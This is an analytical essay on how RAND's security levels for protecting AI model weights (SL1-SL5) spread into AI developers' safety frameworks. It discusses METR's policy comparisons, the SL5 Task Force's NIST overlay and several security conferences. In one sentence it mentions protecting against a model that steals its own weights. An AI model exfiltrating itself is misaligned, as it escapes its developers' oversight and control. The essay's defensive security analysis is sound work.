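*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, proposes a government programme to reach the report's top level. The United States would spend two to three years developing the means to protect AI systems from the most capable states. Nevo wrote the essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, as part of a collection of ideas for speeding up the use of AI in science and security. The essay is undated, but he probably wrote it between 29 April 2025, the date of a news article it links to, and 22 September, when Google DeepMind replaced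 the version of its framework that the essay criticises.

Nevo gives two reasons why companies will not invest enough in security on their own. First, a company would bear only part of the harm from an attack. For instance, if a foreign state hid a flaw in a model to exploit in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits would not suffer. Second, developers compete intensely, so one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

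He addresses the proposal mainly to the federal government. The National Security Council and the White House science office would lead it, with help from the defence, commerce and energy departments, the intelligence agencies and the National Science Foundation. The work falls into five areas:

- **Software.** The National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, would share methods for finding flaws in developers' code, which can run to billions of lines. DARPA, the military research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended.
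- **Hardware.** The government would help manufacturers build chips that resist tampering. It would also trace components from the factory to the data centre, including their shipping routes, and might stockpile the most critical ones.
- **Personnel.** CISA would develop screening for staff with sensitive access. This might require exceptions to employment law, for which nuclear regulation offers a precedent.
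- **Facilities.** After a feasibility study, the government would build small pilot data centres that can run models but not train them, and then full-scale ones. These would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories.
- **Operations.** The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would lead simulated attacks on important AI systems every quarter. Intelligence agencies would share warnings with developers.

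Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5 security, without requiring it for every advanced model straight away. The tools would be ready if a model turned out to matter greatly for national security, and developing them would not in itself slow AI progress. Developers might then adopt them voluntarily, in return for incentives, or because a law required it. This argument is attractive for a government unsure how dangerous AI will become, but it is less convincing for the full-scale data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars and might not be needed.

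RAND's 2024 report defined SL5 as protection against the theft of weights, and Nevo's proposal extends it to cover malicious changes and sabotage. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also targets this top level.

Nevo uses RAND's scale to criticise two developers. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and SL2 does not protect against criminal syndicates or insiders. He writes that OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

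The first criticism is accurate, but the second goes too far. The same version of OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, requires several kinds of security practice for models at its "High" capability threshold, including access management, multiple layers of defence and auditing. These categories are broad, and the quoted passage does not specify which attackers the practices should stop, so Nevo could fairly have complained that outsiders would struggle to tell how much security OpenAI was promising.

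When Google DeepMind replaced SL2 with SL2+ in April 2026, it addressed the two gaps that Nevo had pointed out. His essay may have contributed to the change, but anyone who compared the company's framework with RAND's definition of SL2 could have raised the same objection.

Anthropic agreed with Nevo in February 2026 that developers need the government's help to defend against states, but it cited RAND's original report for this, so its view more likely came from the report than from Nevo. SL5 remains a goal for the government more than for developers. Neither company's framework requires SL5 for any capability, and the highest level either recommends is SL4.

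### RAND in METR's comparisons

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* could have introduced RAND's levels to a developer writing its first policy. It collects passages from existing policies under headings such as capability thresholds and the security of model weights, so a newcomer can see how other companies handled each subject. Companies had a reason to consult it, because sixteen of them had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and only three had detailed policies when METR issued the first edition on 29 August.

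| Edition | Policies compared | RAND in the section on weight security |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 3 | Cites the final report in a footnote, with no security levels |
| November 2024 | 3 | Unchanged |
| December 2025 | 12 | Quotes Google DeepMind's use of the levels and defines SL2 to SL5 in a footnote |

In the first edition, METR cited RAND's report for the range of possible attackers, "from opportunistic actors to top-priority nation-state operations". The ends of that range correspond roughly to OC2 and OC5, but METR did not use those labels. METR also reproduced Google DeepMind's security tiers, numbered 0 to 4, but left out the RAND equivalents that the company had given for four of them.

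Three months later, METR added passages from Anthropic's rewritten policy, including the requirement to follow established security frameworks but not the item that refers to RAND. A company that relied on either 2024 edition could have found RAND's report through the footnote, but it would not have learned from the edition that the report contained five security levels or that two of the three developers had cited RAND's work.

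The comparison had grown to twelve policies by the next edition, in March 2025. METR found commitments on weight security in all of them except that of the South Korean company Naver. Google DeepMind had switched to RAND's numbered levels the month before.

METR's December 2025 edition quotes Google DeepMind's statement that its security levels follow RAND's framework, lists the level the company recommends for each capability, and explains the scale in a footnote. The footnote slightly overstates SL5. It describes the level as intended to "thwart" most top-priority operations, whereas RAND requires only that one could plausibly claim it does so.

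RAND's levels therefore entered the comparison after November 2024 and by December 2025. METR included them because it was reporting the choice of a developer that had adopted them. METR calls the document descriptive and says it does not represent METR's recommendations. The introduction to the section on weights says that stronger measures "are recommended" as models become more dangerous, but METR does not say who recommends them or endorse a RAND level.

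### Shared wording among the twelve policies

Only two of the eleven passages on weight security in the December 2025 edition mention RAND, one from Google DeepMind and one from Magic, which develops AI models for writing code. Magic promised to follow RAND's recommendations once its models became proficient at certain dangerous tasks, but did not specify a security level.

Magic's policy already existed in August 2024, when METR mentioned it in a footnote to the first edition of its comparison. If the policy cited RAND's report from the start, Magic did not find the report through METR's comparison.

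In a conference talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Christopher Painter said that RAND's report had been "very influential" on many companies' policies. He described the usual pattern as a set of rising tiers, with ordinary commercial practice at the bottom and something like SL3 above it. The eleven passages contain only two explicit mentions of RAND, but this seems to be weak evidence against his claim, because METR again left out Anthropic's reference and a policy's wording can reflect RAND's influence without naming RAND.

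Microsoft's policy is the most likely example of such influence. METR quotes it as requiring, for high-risk models, security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". RAND defines SL3 by the same two types of attacker. The pairing plausibly came from RAND's report or a document that drew on it, though Microsoft's security team could have chosen it independently.

A second phrase suggests that Microsoft drew on Google DeepMind's framework. Microsoft expects to need "high-trust developer environments", with hardened, tamper-resistant workstations and enhanced logging, for its most dangerous models. Google DeepMind had used the same name for its level 3 in May 2024 and described the workstations in much the same way. METR's 2024 editions reproduced the name but not the description of the workstations, so Microsoft could not have taken the whole idea from those excerpts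 alone. Microsoft's drafters had more likely read Google DeepMind's framework itself, which listed RAND's L4 as the approximate equivalent of that level. The two companies could also have shared a source, or discussed the matter at the Forum, to which both belonged.

If Microsoft did borrow the phrase, a rival's published framework may have spread RAND's ideas more effectively than a third-party comparison. The framework gave the details together with the RAND equivalents and showed that a competitor was willing to make the promise.

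METR's comparison also shows how matching security levels by number can mislead. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, has four security levels of its own. Its level 2 should make it highly unlikely that criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups could obtain a model's weights. In the same section, Google DeepMind's level 2 means RAND's SL2, which is only meant to stop most professional opportunistic efforts. G42's stated goal is much more demanding, even though both are called level 2.

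### METR's sample framework

METR also wrote a policy that developers could copy. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* takes the point of view of an imaginary developer and follows a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR put it in the public domain and offered it in English, French and Chinese. This early version appears to date from April 2025, based on its file name. METR then adapted the text to a later version of the EU code under the same title, and last updated it on 13 August 2025.

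Both versions use RAND's levels as requirements, and for weapons and cyberattacks they are stricter than Google DeepMind's framework was at the time.

| Dangerous capability | METR's early version | METR's August 2025 version | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | SL3 | SL3 | SL2 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | SL3 | SL3 | SL2 |
| AI research | SL4+ | SL3 or higher | SL3 for acceleration, SL4 for full automation |

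The documents define these capabilities differently, so the levels are only roughly comparable. METR also changed its definitions between the two versions. The early version set the threshold for cyberattacks at a model that could independently match the sophistication and scale of a state's operations. The August version set it at a model that could solve, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. The August version therefore calls for SL3 at an earlier stage, although the level itself did not change.

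For AI research, METR lowered both the capability threshold and the required security level. The early version applied SL4+ to a model that could roughly double the pace of progress or cheaply replace junior researchers. The August version applies SL3 "or higher" to a model that succeeds half the time at research projects that take experts at least eight hours, or that more than doubles researchers' speed. METR acknowledged in the early version that nobody had yet developed SL4+ measures, so a developer that copied that version would have promised security that did not exist.

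The August wording leaves some doubt about what a developer would be promising. For cyberattacks, METR refers to the "SL3 security goal", but for chemical and biological weapons it refers to "SL3 standards", which could mean either that goal or RAND's benchmark measures. METR probably did not intend a difference, but a company that copied the text would have to decide which meaning to adopt. For models that can do AI research, METR also asks for protection against a model that steals its own weights, a danger that RAND's levels were not designed for.

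METR does not recommend the levels here either. It says the sample does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework and warns that the measures may not be sufficient for the dangers they address. On its *Published company policies* page, METR calls its samples "illustrative only". In practice, these disclaimers may matter less than the sample text, because a company in a hurry might keep SL3 just because it was already there. METR also offers on that page to talk to developers about their policies, and it could pass on RAND's terms in those conversations without any published record.

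Google DeepMind had already required a RAND level for each capability in February 2025, so METR's samples came too late to have given it the idea. The samples also drew partly on METR's own comparison of existing policies. They are more likely to have influenced companies that had yet to write a framework, particularly those preparing for the EU code.

In the first footnote of version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind links to METR's index of published policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, alongside documents from the British government, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum. The index lists *Common Elements* as further reading, so the company's drafters could easily have found the comparison. Google DeepMind had already been referring to RAND's levels for sixteen months when it published version 3.0. It kept SL2 for weapons and cyberattacks in that version, less than six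 weeks after METR had updated a sample that set SL3 for both.

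## The SL5 Task Force and conference discussions

The SL5 Task Force is a group of security specialists working out how an AI developer could reach RAND's highest security level. Engineers from AI developers take part, discussing specific controls with people from government, chip makers and data centre operators. These engineers get to know RAND's scale much better than people who see it in a footnote or a sample policy. Developers' staff also appear on the same programmes as RAND's authors at security conferences, though these last only a day or two.

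The Task Force began in March 2025, a month after Google DeepMind tied its capability thresholds to numbered RAND levels, so it cannot be how the levels first reached Google DeepMind or Anthropic. It may have influenced what the two companies did next, or made the scale familiar at companies that had not yet used it.

### Origins, members and aim

The Task Force started at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, under Lisa Thiergart and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner. Thiergart came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*, a biography from a training programme for AI safety researchers, she founded and led that nonprofit's technical governance team, which worked on subjects such as hardware security.

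The task force wants American developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The institute's staff biography *Lisa Thiergart* gives one to three months, and the group's draft standard of March 2026 gives six. Like Nevo's proposal for a national programme, the project is meant to give developers an option. They would do the slow work in advance, by 2028 or 2029, and decide later whether to switch to SL5.

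Thiergart and Reiner organised the group into two tracks. In the executive track, senior people from AI developers, data centre operators, chip makers and government identify obstacles and advise on strategy. In the technical track, engineers and researchers develop and test proposals in five working groups, on machine, network, software, supply chain and personnel security.

The group grew quickly. It had around 40 people on 30 May 2025, according to *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk at an event run by the research organisation FAR.AI. The institute's page lists about 50, and by March 2026 the technical track alone had 100. These totals include government specialists and suppliers, so the number who work for AI developers is unknown.

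The Task Force now appears to be independent of the institute. MATS's page for prospective researchers, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, describes Thiergart as founder and chief executive of Security Level 5, a security laboratory, and lists her post at the institute among her previous jobs. The page uses the names Security Level 5 and SL5 Task Force for the same team.

### Developers' staff in the group

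Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues thank 19 people by name in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the group's draft standard. Eight of them work for an AI developer or used to work for Google:

- Anthropic: Jason Clinton, by then deputy chief information security officer, with Jarrah Bloomfield, Keri Warr and Paul Crowley
- OpenAI: Dane Stuckey, chief information security officer
- Formerly Google: Vijay Bolina, who ran security at Google DeepMind, Phil Venables, who did so at Google Cloud, and Eric Grosse, a former vice president for security and privacy engineering

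Clinton, Bolina and Venables already knew the levels from advising RAND on its report. On the Task Force, they worked on the levels in more detail.

OpenAI's case is less clear. Stuckey, who runs OpenAI's security, is the first person publicly recorded as working with RAND's terms while employed there, but this doesn't show that the company has committed to RAND's levels. The passage on weight security that METR quoted from OpenAI's policy in December 2025, nine months after the Task Force began, did not mention RAND. Stuckey may have joined too late to affect that text, or he may have thought the levels useful for engineering but unnecessary in a public policy.

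Anthropic changed its policy while its staff were taking part in the Task Force. In February 2026 the company recommended SL4 for the whole industry and promised "moonshot" security projects with a goal close to SL5. The Task Force may have helped Anthropic's engineers judge how much work the upper levels involve. But Anthropic cited RAND's 2024 report, not the Task Force, when it wrote that protection against states was not yet possible, and it recommended a lower level than the Task Force's SL5. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy rewrite, had his own earlier connection with the RAND report.

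No one is listed as a current employee of Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or xAI. Employees of those companies may still have contributed, because the list was unfinished in March 2026, included only people who wanted acknowledgment, and covers a small fraction of a technical track of 100. Thiergart and colleagues say that the list records a person's contribution and not necessarily their endorsement of the whole document.

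The Task Force probably did more to spread RAND's terms among developers' suppliers than among developers themselves. The list includes the security chief of Fluidstack, which runs data centres, and the heads of several startups working on secure hardware and computing. These companies do not write frontier safety frameworks, but developers will need their products in order to reach SL5.

### From a one-line goal to a list of controls

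RAND's one-sentence definition of SL5 is not detailed enough for an engineer to build a data centre from. Its benchmark measures are more detailed, but RAND's experts disagreed more about SL5 than about any other level. The Task Force tried to fill this gap by drafting requirements that a developer could give to its builders, suppliers and security staff. The draft is dated March 2026 and came out as a paper in May.

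The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay adds to the catalogue without changing its text. Many of NIST's controls contain blanks for details such as how often to repeat a test or which staff a rule applies to. The Task Force fills in some of these blanks and adds guidance for AI developers.

Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for this choice. High-security organisations have long used the catalogue, companies that already follow it can adopt the additions easily, and the format shows exactly where SL5 requires more than existing rules.

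In control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", for example, NIST asks an organisation to stop information from leaving its systems without permission, and to test this at intervals it chooses. The Task Force adds that a developer should install hardware that limits how fast data can leave the area holding the weights. The limit should be so low that copying the weights out would take impractically long, even if nobody noticed the attempt.

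If the weights fill one terabyte, roughly the size of Anthropic's file in late 2023, a thief would need about 93 days of uninterrupted copying to get them out over an outgoing connection limited to one megabit per second. Researchers could still receive roughly 20,000 English words per second from the model. The Task Force lists the right limit among its open questions. It also warns that the control works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A developer could save capacity by sending only the model's final answers, without its intermediate reasoning.

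Anthropic was already familiar with limits of this kind. Karnofsky wrote that the company had concentrated on slowing the flow of data out of its systems, and four of its employees contributed to the draft. The control may therefore have come partly from Anthropic's experience, which would mean the company was helping to define SL5 as well as learning about it.

Other entries follow the same pattern:

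| NIST control | NIST's requirement | The Task Force's addition |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two people approve the commands that an organisation selects | For operations on weights, at least one of them must hold the highest staff sensitivity level |
| PE-2(3), unescorted access | Only people with suitable authorisation may enter without an escort | Only staff at the highest level qualify, and two must be present at all times |
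| PS-3, personnel screening | Screen staff before they get access, and again later | Repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest |
| SC-29, heterogeneity | Use varied technology for selected components | Install encryption devices from two different suppliers on every link between sites |
| SI-7(15), code authentication | Check digital signatures on selected software | Check all code that runs on AI chips in the area holding the weights |

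RAND's SL3 benchmark already includes approval by more than one person. The SL5 version adds a rule about who may give it, because a state could recruit or plant an employee who would pass ordinary background checks.

Besides weights, the draft also covers research, software, and the data that goes into and comes out of a model. It aims to prevent sabotage and disruption as well as theft. A promise to meet this standard would therefore commit a developer to more than RAND's original SL5.

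### Why buildings, chips and staff come first

The first version contains about 40 controls from ten of the catalogue's families. Thiergart and colleagues chose controls that take years to prepare, because a developer that starts on them only when it needs SL5 will be too late. Most of the remaining controls will come from existing government rules for sensitive systems, which a company can follow without waiting for new buildings or chips.

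The buildings follow ICD 705, the American intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where staff handle highly classified information. An SL5 room needs a continuous barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against radio signals, and a double set of interlocking doors at each entrance. The standard prohibits wireless devices and allows windows only where safety codes require them. A company cannot easily add these features to a finished data centre.

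Chips take even longer to change, because manufacturers have to design security features in before production. The standard calls for AI chips that deny the surrounding computer access to their memory, so that an intruder who controls the computer still cannot read the weights. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips offer some protection of this kind, but rely on a separate processor to enforce it. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to tell manufacturers their requirements while a chip is still being designed.

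Staffing is slow because a company has to set up a vetting programme and put its employees through it. The Task Force proposes five sensitivity levels for jobs, from ordinary office access to direct responsibility for the weights. Every employee would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. The most sensitive posts would also require interviews with the candidate and their referees.

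Thiergart had explained in her May 2025 talk why developers could not simply copy government practice. Official clearances take too long, many of the companies' technical staff are not American citizens, and strictly dividing information among staff would slow research too much. Few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre in the desert. The draft partly addresses each problem. Companies do their own vetting, and researchers can work from shielded offices in cities such as San Francisco and test new code quickly if they do so outside the area that holds the weights.

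Another difficulty is that the SL5 network has no connection to any outside network, which seems to conflict with a developer's business. Dan Lahav, a co-author of RAND's report, said in *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk with Nevo (transcript on FAR.AI's website), that leading AI companies are essentially startups that want the whole world to use their product over the internet, whereas a nuclear programme can keep its centrifuges in an isolated place. The Task Force avoids the conflict by covering only training and internal use. It mainly has in mind a developer close to automating AI research, whose model would by then be worth more in its own laboratories than on the market.

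Training across several sites may also become impractical, because each area that holds weights has to fit inside one facility and large transfers between these areas have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates on such drives once a day, but call the idea speculative.

They also say they do not know whether private vetting can catch a spy sent by a capable state, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. They question how much assurance a company gives when it certifies its own buildings. A developer could therefore follow every control in the draft and still fall short of SL5's goal. An auditor could check the controls one by one, which nobody can do with RAND's one-sentence definition, but would still have to judge whether the controls would stop a state.

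### No known adoption by a developer

No developer is known to have adopted the standard or tested it on its own models. Thiergart's team is running the closest thing to a pilot. MATS says the team is building mock SL5 data centres "in coordination with frontier AI labs" and plans a prototype with them within the year. It does not name the labs or say what they contribute, which could be engineers, money or only comments on the designs.

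The draft is also a poor candidate for adoption so far, because it covers only part of what SL5 requires and Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise it substantially after hearing from developers. The team plans to produce a second version and guidance on implementing it, and to work with NIST and developers on voluntary industry standards. The prototype could provide much better evidence of uptake if a named developer ran one of its own models on it and published the results.

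### Thiergart's estimate of developers' security

In her talk at the FAR.AI event, Thiergart said that most people had "probably read" RAND's report by then, but she still briefly explained the levels. Her remark suggests that the scale was common knowledge among people interested in AI security a year after RAND published it. But she directed her advice at policymakers, governance researchers and security specialists, so the remark is weak evidence of how many of the developers' own staff had read the report.

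She then graded the developers by level. She thought most leading companies were finishing SL2 and becoming solid at SL3, that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly.

Thiergart was in a better position than most to make this estimate because she was working with developers' security engineers at the time. But she named no company and did not explain whether she was judging by RAND's goals or its benchmark measures. She also mentioned that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops. Keeping them there would fail RAND's SL3 benchmark, which requires that staff not handle the weights directly. She may have meant that the companies were putting many SL3 measures in place, not that they had reached SL3.

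Her estimate applied RAND's scale to developers whether or not their policies used it. An outsider can do this without a developer's consent, so the talk is evidence that specialists had adopted the levels, but not that any company had committed to them.

### The AI Security Forum

Developers' security staff and RAND's lead author have spoken at the same conference at least twice. The AI Security Forum, held alongside the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas, was planned for about 180 people on 8 August 2024, ten weeks after RAND's final report. Its keynote speakers included Sella Nevo, Clinton and Mikel Rodriguez, who led simulated attacks on AI systems at Google DeepMind. Clinton spoke about AI companies' progress on security, and Rodriguez spoke about testing models' hacking abilities, which has less to do with protecting weights.

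Six months later, Google DeepMind replaced its own tiers with RAND's levels. Rodriguez could have heard Nevo explain the levels at the Forum in Las Vegas, but Google DeepMind had known about them since at least May 2024. The meeting could have made the company more confident that others in the field understood the scale, but no known account of its decision mentions the Forum.

The AI Security Forum's organisers made the security of model weights a core theme of the 2025 event, planned for about 200 people on 7 August. According to the schedule, Nevo, lead author of the RAND report, opened with a talk on the state of AI security, and Clinton followed with "The Path to ASL-3 at Anthropic". Clinton's title used Anthropic's own scale, which fits the company's policy at the time. That policy cited the RAND report but assigned no RAND level. Clinton may still have compared the two scales during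 his talk.

The AI Security Forum's *AI Sec Forum People* also lists Bolina, Lahav and Wim van der Schoot, a security engineer at Anthropic, for that year. Most of these people had long known about RAND's levels. The Forum chose its participants from applicants who worked on AI security, so it was better suited to detailed discussion than to reaching newcomers. A security engineer from a company without a framework could still have learned about the levels there, but none is among the published names.

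There is no known public recording of a developer's security chief using RAND's levels at the Forum. Speakers may have talked more freely in smaller sessions or over dinner, where a company can describe its weaknesses without telling potential attackers. The Task Force's working groups offer the same privacy. The conversations most likely to have influenced a developer may therefore have left no public record.

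### RAND's levels at a NIST workshop

NIST (2026) scheduled talks on two of RAND's levels at a workshop on AI data centre security on 22 and 23 July. In one session, Thiergart was to present the SL5 overlay and Jair Aguirre of RAND a standard for SL3. On the second day, Luis Cosio, who works with Thiergart, was to speak about AI705, which adapts the intelligence agencies' building rules to AI data centres.

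Amazon was the only large AI developer with a speaker on the agenda. Lowell Wofford of AWS, its cloud business, was due to compare the security of AI with that of scientific supercomputers and to help lead a discussion on computing infrastructure. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Meta may have been in the audience, but none are listed as speakers or session chairs. The workshop came two weeks after the latest version of Anthropic's policy, so it cannot have led to any reference to RAND in the frameworks of Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

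A month later, RAND published its own detailed standard for a lower level, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026). It contains 262 controls against criminal groups and insiders, adapted from the same NIST catalogue that the Task Force had used. RAND designed the controls to be introduced in stages within 6 to 12 months. Although the Task Force published its overlay first, RAND did not need it as a model, because the catalogue is the usual starting point for high-security systems.

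A company that promises SL3 can now point to a specific list, which makes the promise easier to check. At the same NIST session, Bennett Tomlinson of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation spoke about a framework for a data centre security standard. If the government builds RAND's levels into such a standard, developers may adopt them to satisfy government customers or regulators, whether or not their engineers have worked with the Task Force.

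## The case for independent arrival and for direct reading

A developer's engineers could have built security levels like RAND's from older practice (independent arrival) or taken them from the published report (direct reading). Both explanations are simpler than the routes through people and organisations, so those routes are needed only to explain what these two cannot.

### Older graded schemes

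People graded protection in numbered levels long before AI developers had model weights to protect. American biosafety rules sort laboratories into four levels by the danger of the organisms they handle. FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that encrypts data), also has four levels. ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, is closest to RAND's scheme because it grades protection by the attacker's skill, resources and motivation.

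RAND (2024) cites FIPS 140-3 and ISA/IEC 62443 as examples of the more prescriptive approach it favours. It also based its levels partly on other organisations' scales. CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, describes stages of "zero trust", in which a network checks every request, even one from inside the company. RAND asks for CISA's "Traditional" stage at SL1, "Initial" at SL2 and "Advanced" at SL3. At SL3 it also asks for a NIST standard for protecting sensitive government information and, in future, the top level of the Defense Department's certification scheme for contractors. RAND also drew on Microsoft's "Failure Modes in Machine Learning", so the report used at least one developer's published work.

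A security team that had never heard of RAND could therefore have adopted many of the same controls by following the same guidance. This is most likely at the lowest levels. RAND describes SL2 as mainly applying the fundamentals and the latest industry practice everywhere, without blind spots. If a developer's basic security resembles SL2, that is almost no evidence that it used RAND's report.

The idea of matching stricter safeguards to more dangerous models did not come from RAND either. Anthropic, which based its safety levels loosely on biosafety levels, credited ARC Evals (now METR) with originating the kind of policy it was adopting. Google DeepMind began its first framework with links to work on the same idea by the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI.

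Independent arrival is also plausible at the top of the scale, because anyone trying to keep secrets from a state is likely to look at how states protect their own. In its first policy, Anthropic guessed that security for ASL-4, its next level up, might involve rooms built to intelligence agencies' standards, software protection fit for top-secret information, and confidential computing. It did not attribute this sketch to RAND. The SL5 Task Force later turned to the intelligence agencies' building rules as well.

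### Anthropic took the measures and Google DeepMind took the labels

Independent arrival explains the details much less well. The two companies borrowed different things from RAND, so the origins of the words and the measures need separate explanations.

Anthropic used its own labels, but its 2023 lists of security measures are strikingly close to the benchmarks that RAND published eight months later.

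| Subject | Anthropic, September 2023 | RAND, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | ASL-2: "regulate weight copies on company networks" | SL2: "monitoring of weight copies across the organization network" |
| Combining security tools | ASL-2: "integrated security approaches" | SL2: "integrated security approaches" |
| Automatic enforcement | ASL-3: "enforce security through code, limiting reliance on manual compliance" | SL3: "through code rather than manual compliance" |
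| Queries to the model | ASL-3: limits on "the number of inferences for each set of credentials" | SL3: limits on "the number of inferences using the same credentials" |
| Decoys | ASL-3: "effective honeypots" | SL3: "effective honeypots" |

Two security teams might independently think of decoys (honeypots) or of limiting queries to the model, but they would be unlikely to choose the same words so often. The honeypots are especially strong evidence of direct reading, because many of RAND's own experts thought them ineffective and the Frontier Model Forum left them out of its security brief.

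Anthropic and RAND also sorted security measures into levels in similar ways. Most of the measures Anthropic listed for ASL-2 later appeared in RAND's SL2 benchmark, and most of those for ASL-3 appeared at SL3. For example, ASL-2 and SL2 both include visitor logs, reviews of suppliers' security and rewards for people who report flaws. ASL-3 and SL3 both include searches of the premises, a central store for the weights and regular checks for intruders who have already got in. However, Anthropic placed its insider risk programme one level lower than RAND did, and NIST's framework for secure software development one level higher.

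Anthropic said both lists were based on the forthcoming report and named Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav as two of its authors. Anthropic's staff had evidently seen a draft, or something equally detailed, in which RAND had already begun to sort measures by level. Some items may have come from Anthropic to RAND, since RAND was consulting Anthropic's staff at the time. Either way, the two lists have a common origin, which rules out independent arrival for most of these measures.

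It is harder to tell where Anthropic's security goals came from. They resemble RAND's goals for SL2 and SL3, and Anthropic was in contact with RAND's authors before either side published, so either could have influenced the other.

Anthropic (2024) replaced the detailed lists with general requirements. It referred to honeypots as "intruder deception techniques" and listed RAND's report among other guidance. A reader who had only the 2024 version might reasonably conclude that Anthropic had derived its controls from standard practice. The same may be true of other developers whose policies describe security in general terms, so the absence of RAND's vocabulary is poor evidence that RAND didn't influence a company.

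Google DeepMind did the reverse, adopting RAND's labels but keeping its own measures. In the current version of its framework, it says it implements security through Google's Secure AI Framework, an in-house approach that covers everything from data centres to applications, and through infrastructure shared with Google's other products. It uses RAND's levels to describe how strong the resulting security should be.

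The labels themselves must have come from RAND. "SL3" alone might come from ISA/IEC 62443, but that series stops at level 4 and has no OC3. Google DeepMind also cites RAND for both terms.

The origin of some measures cannot be determined. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes hardware that limits the rate of output, so Anthropic could have got the idea for its own limits on outgoing data from RAND. But RAND also points out that frontier models fill terabytes and that their size makes theft easier to prevent. An engineer responsible for a file that large could easily think of limiting outgoing data without having read RAND's work.

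### A report written for security teams

The direct-reading explanation requires very few assumptions. RAND wrote its report partly for developers' security teams, published it free and encouraged people to link to it. Each level has a definition of a sentence or two, a table of measures with short names, and a longer explanation in an appendix. Someone drafting a policy could read the definition of SL3 in a minute, and engineers could consult the appendix for detail.

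The report was also easy to find. RAND announced it in its newsletter, and SecurityWeek, a trade publication for security professionals, linked to the full text. A security engineer at an AI developer might have come across it while keeping up with the field.

Google DeepMind has clearly read RAND's report closely, since its framework relies on the report's distinction between goals and benchmark measures and cites the page numbers. People rarely pick up a distinction like this from a conference talk. The company also gives usefulness as a reason for relying on RAND, but only for models that can speed up AI research.

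A developer's staff could have heard about the report from someone and also read it themselves. For example, a security chief who had advised RAND could have recommended it to the policy team, who then read it and cited the page. The recommendation would have mattered only if the policy team would otherwise have missed the report. Once RAND had published the final version, a team writing about the security of model weights was unlikely to miss it. Before the interim report came out, nobody could read either version without help from RAND or one of its consultants.

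### The timing test

A source can explain a company's first reference to RAND only if it came before that reference and mentioned RAND's work. The table applies this test to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a later adopter, Magic, whose policy existed by 29 August 2024. Magic's result depends on its policy having cited RAND from the start, which is uncertain.

| Possible source | Available from | Anthropic, 19 September 2023 | Google DeepMind, 17 May 2024 | Magic, by 29 August 2024 |
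|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's consultation | By September 2023 | Possible | Possible | Possible, but no known contact |
| Meetings of the Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Barely possible | Possible | Not a member |
| Anthropic's first policy | 19 September 2023 | Not applicable | Possible | Possible |
| RAND's interim report | Late 2023 | Too late | Possible | Possible |
| RAND's final report | 30 May 2024 | Too late | Too late by 13 days | Possible |
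| The Forum's security brief | 31 July 2024 | Too late | Too late | Does not mention RAND |
| AI Security Forum in Las Vegas | 8 August 2024 | Too late | Too late | Barely possible |
| METR's comparison of policies | 29 August 2024 | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| SL5 Task Force | March 2025 | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The result is clearest for Anthropic. At the time of its first reference, neither of RAND's reports was public, and the Forum was less than two months old. Consultation passes the test, and Anthropic says it consulted the authors. Direct reading can explain the reference only if it includes reading an unpublished draft.

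The test rules out the final report, the Forum's brief and the SL5 Task Force as Google DeepMind's source. The company could have learned of the levels from Vijay Bolina, its security chief, or from the interim report, which it cited. The first page of its framework also links to Anthropic's announcement, and anyone who went on to read Anthropic's full policy would have found a mention of RAND's forthcoming report and the names of two of its authors. Reading the interim report directly is enough to explain what Google DeepMind wrote, and Bolina may have made the company more likely to read it.

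Magic is the best case for a developer reading RAND's work directly, without an intermediary. It does not belong to the Forum, none of RAND's named consultants is known to have worked there, and METR's comparison came too late to have been its source. Magic could have used the interim report or the final one, which had been out for at most three months. But many of RAND's interviewees remain anonymous, so an unrecorded contact is still possible.

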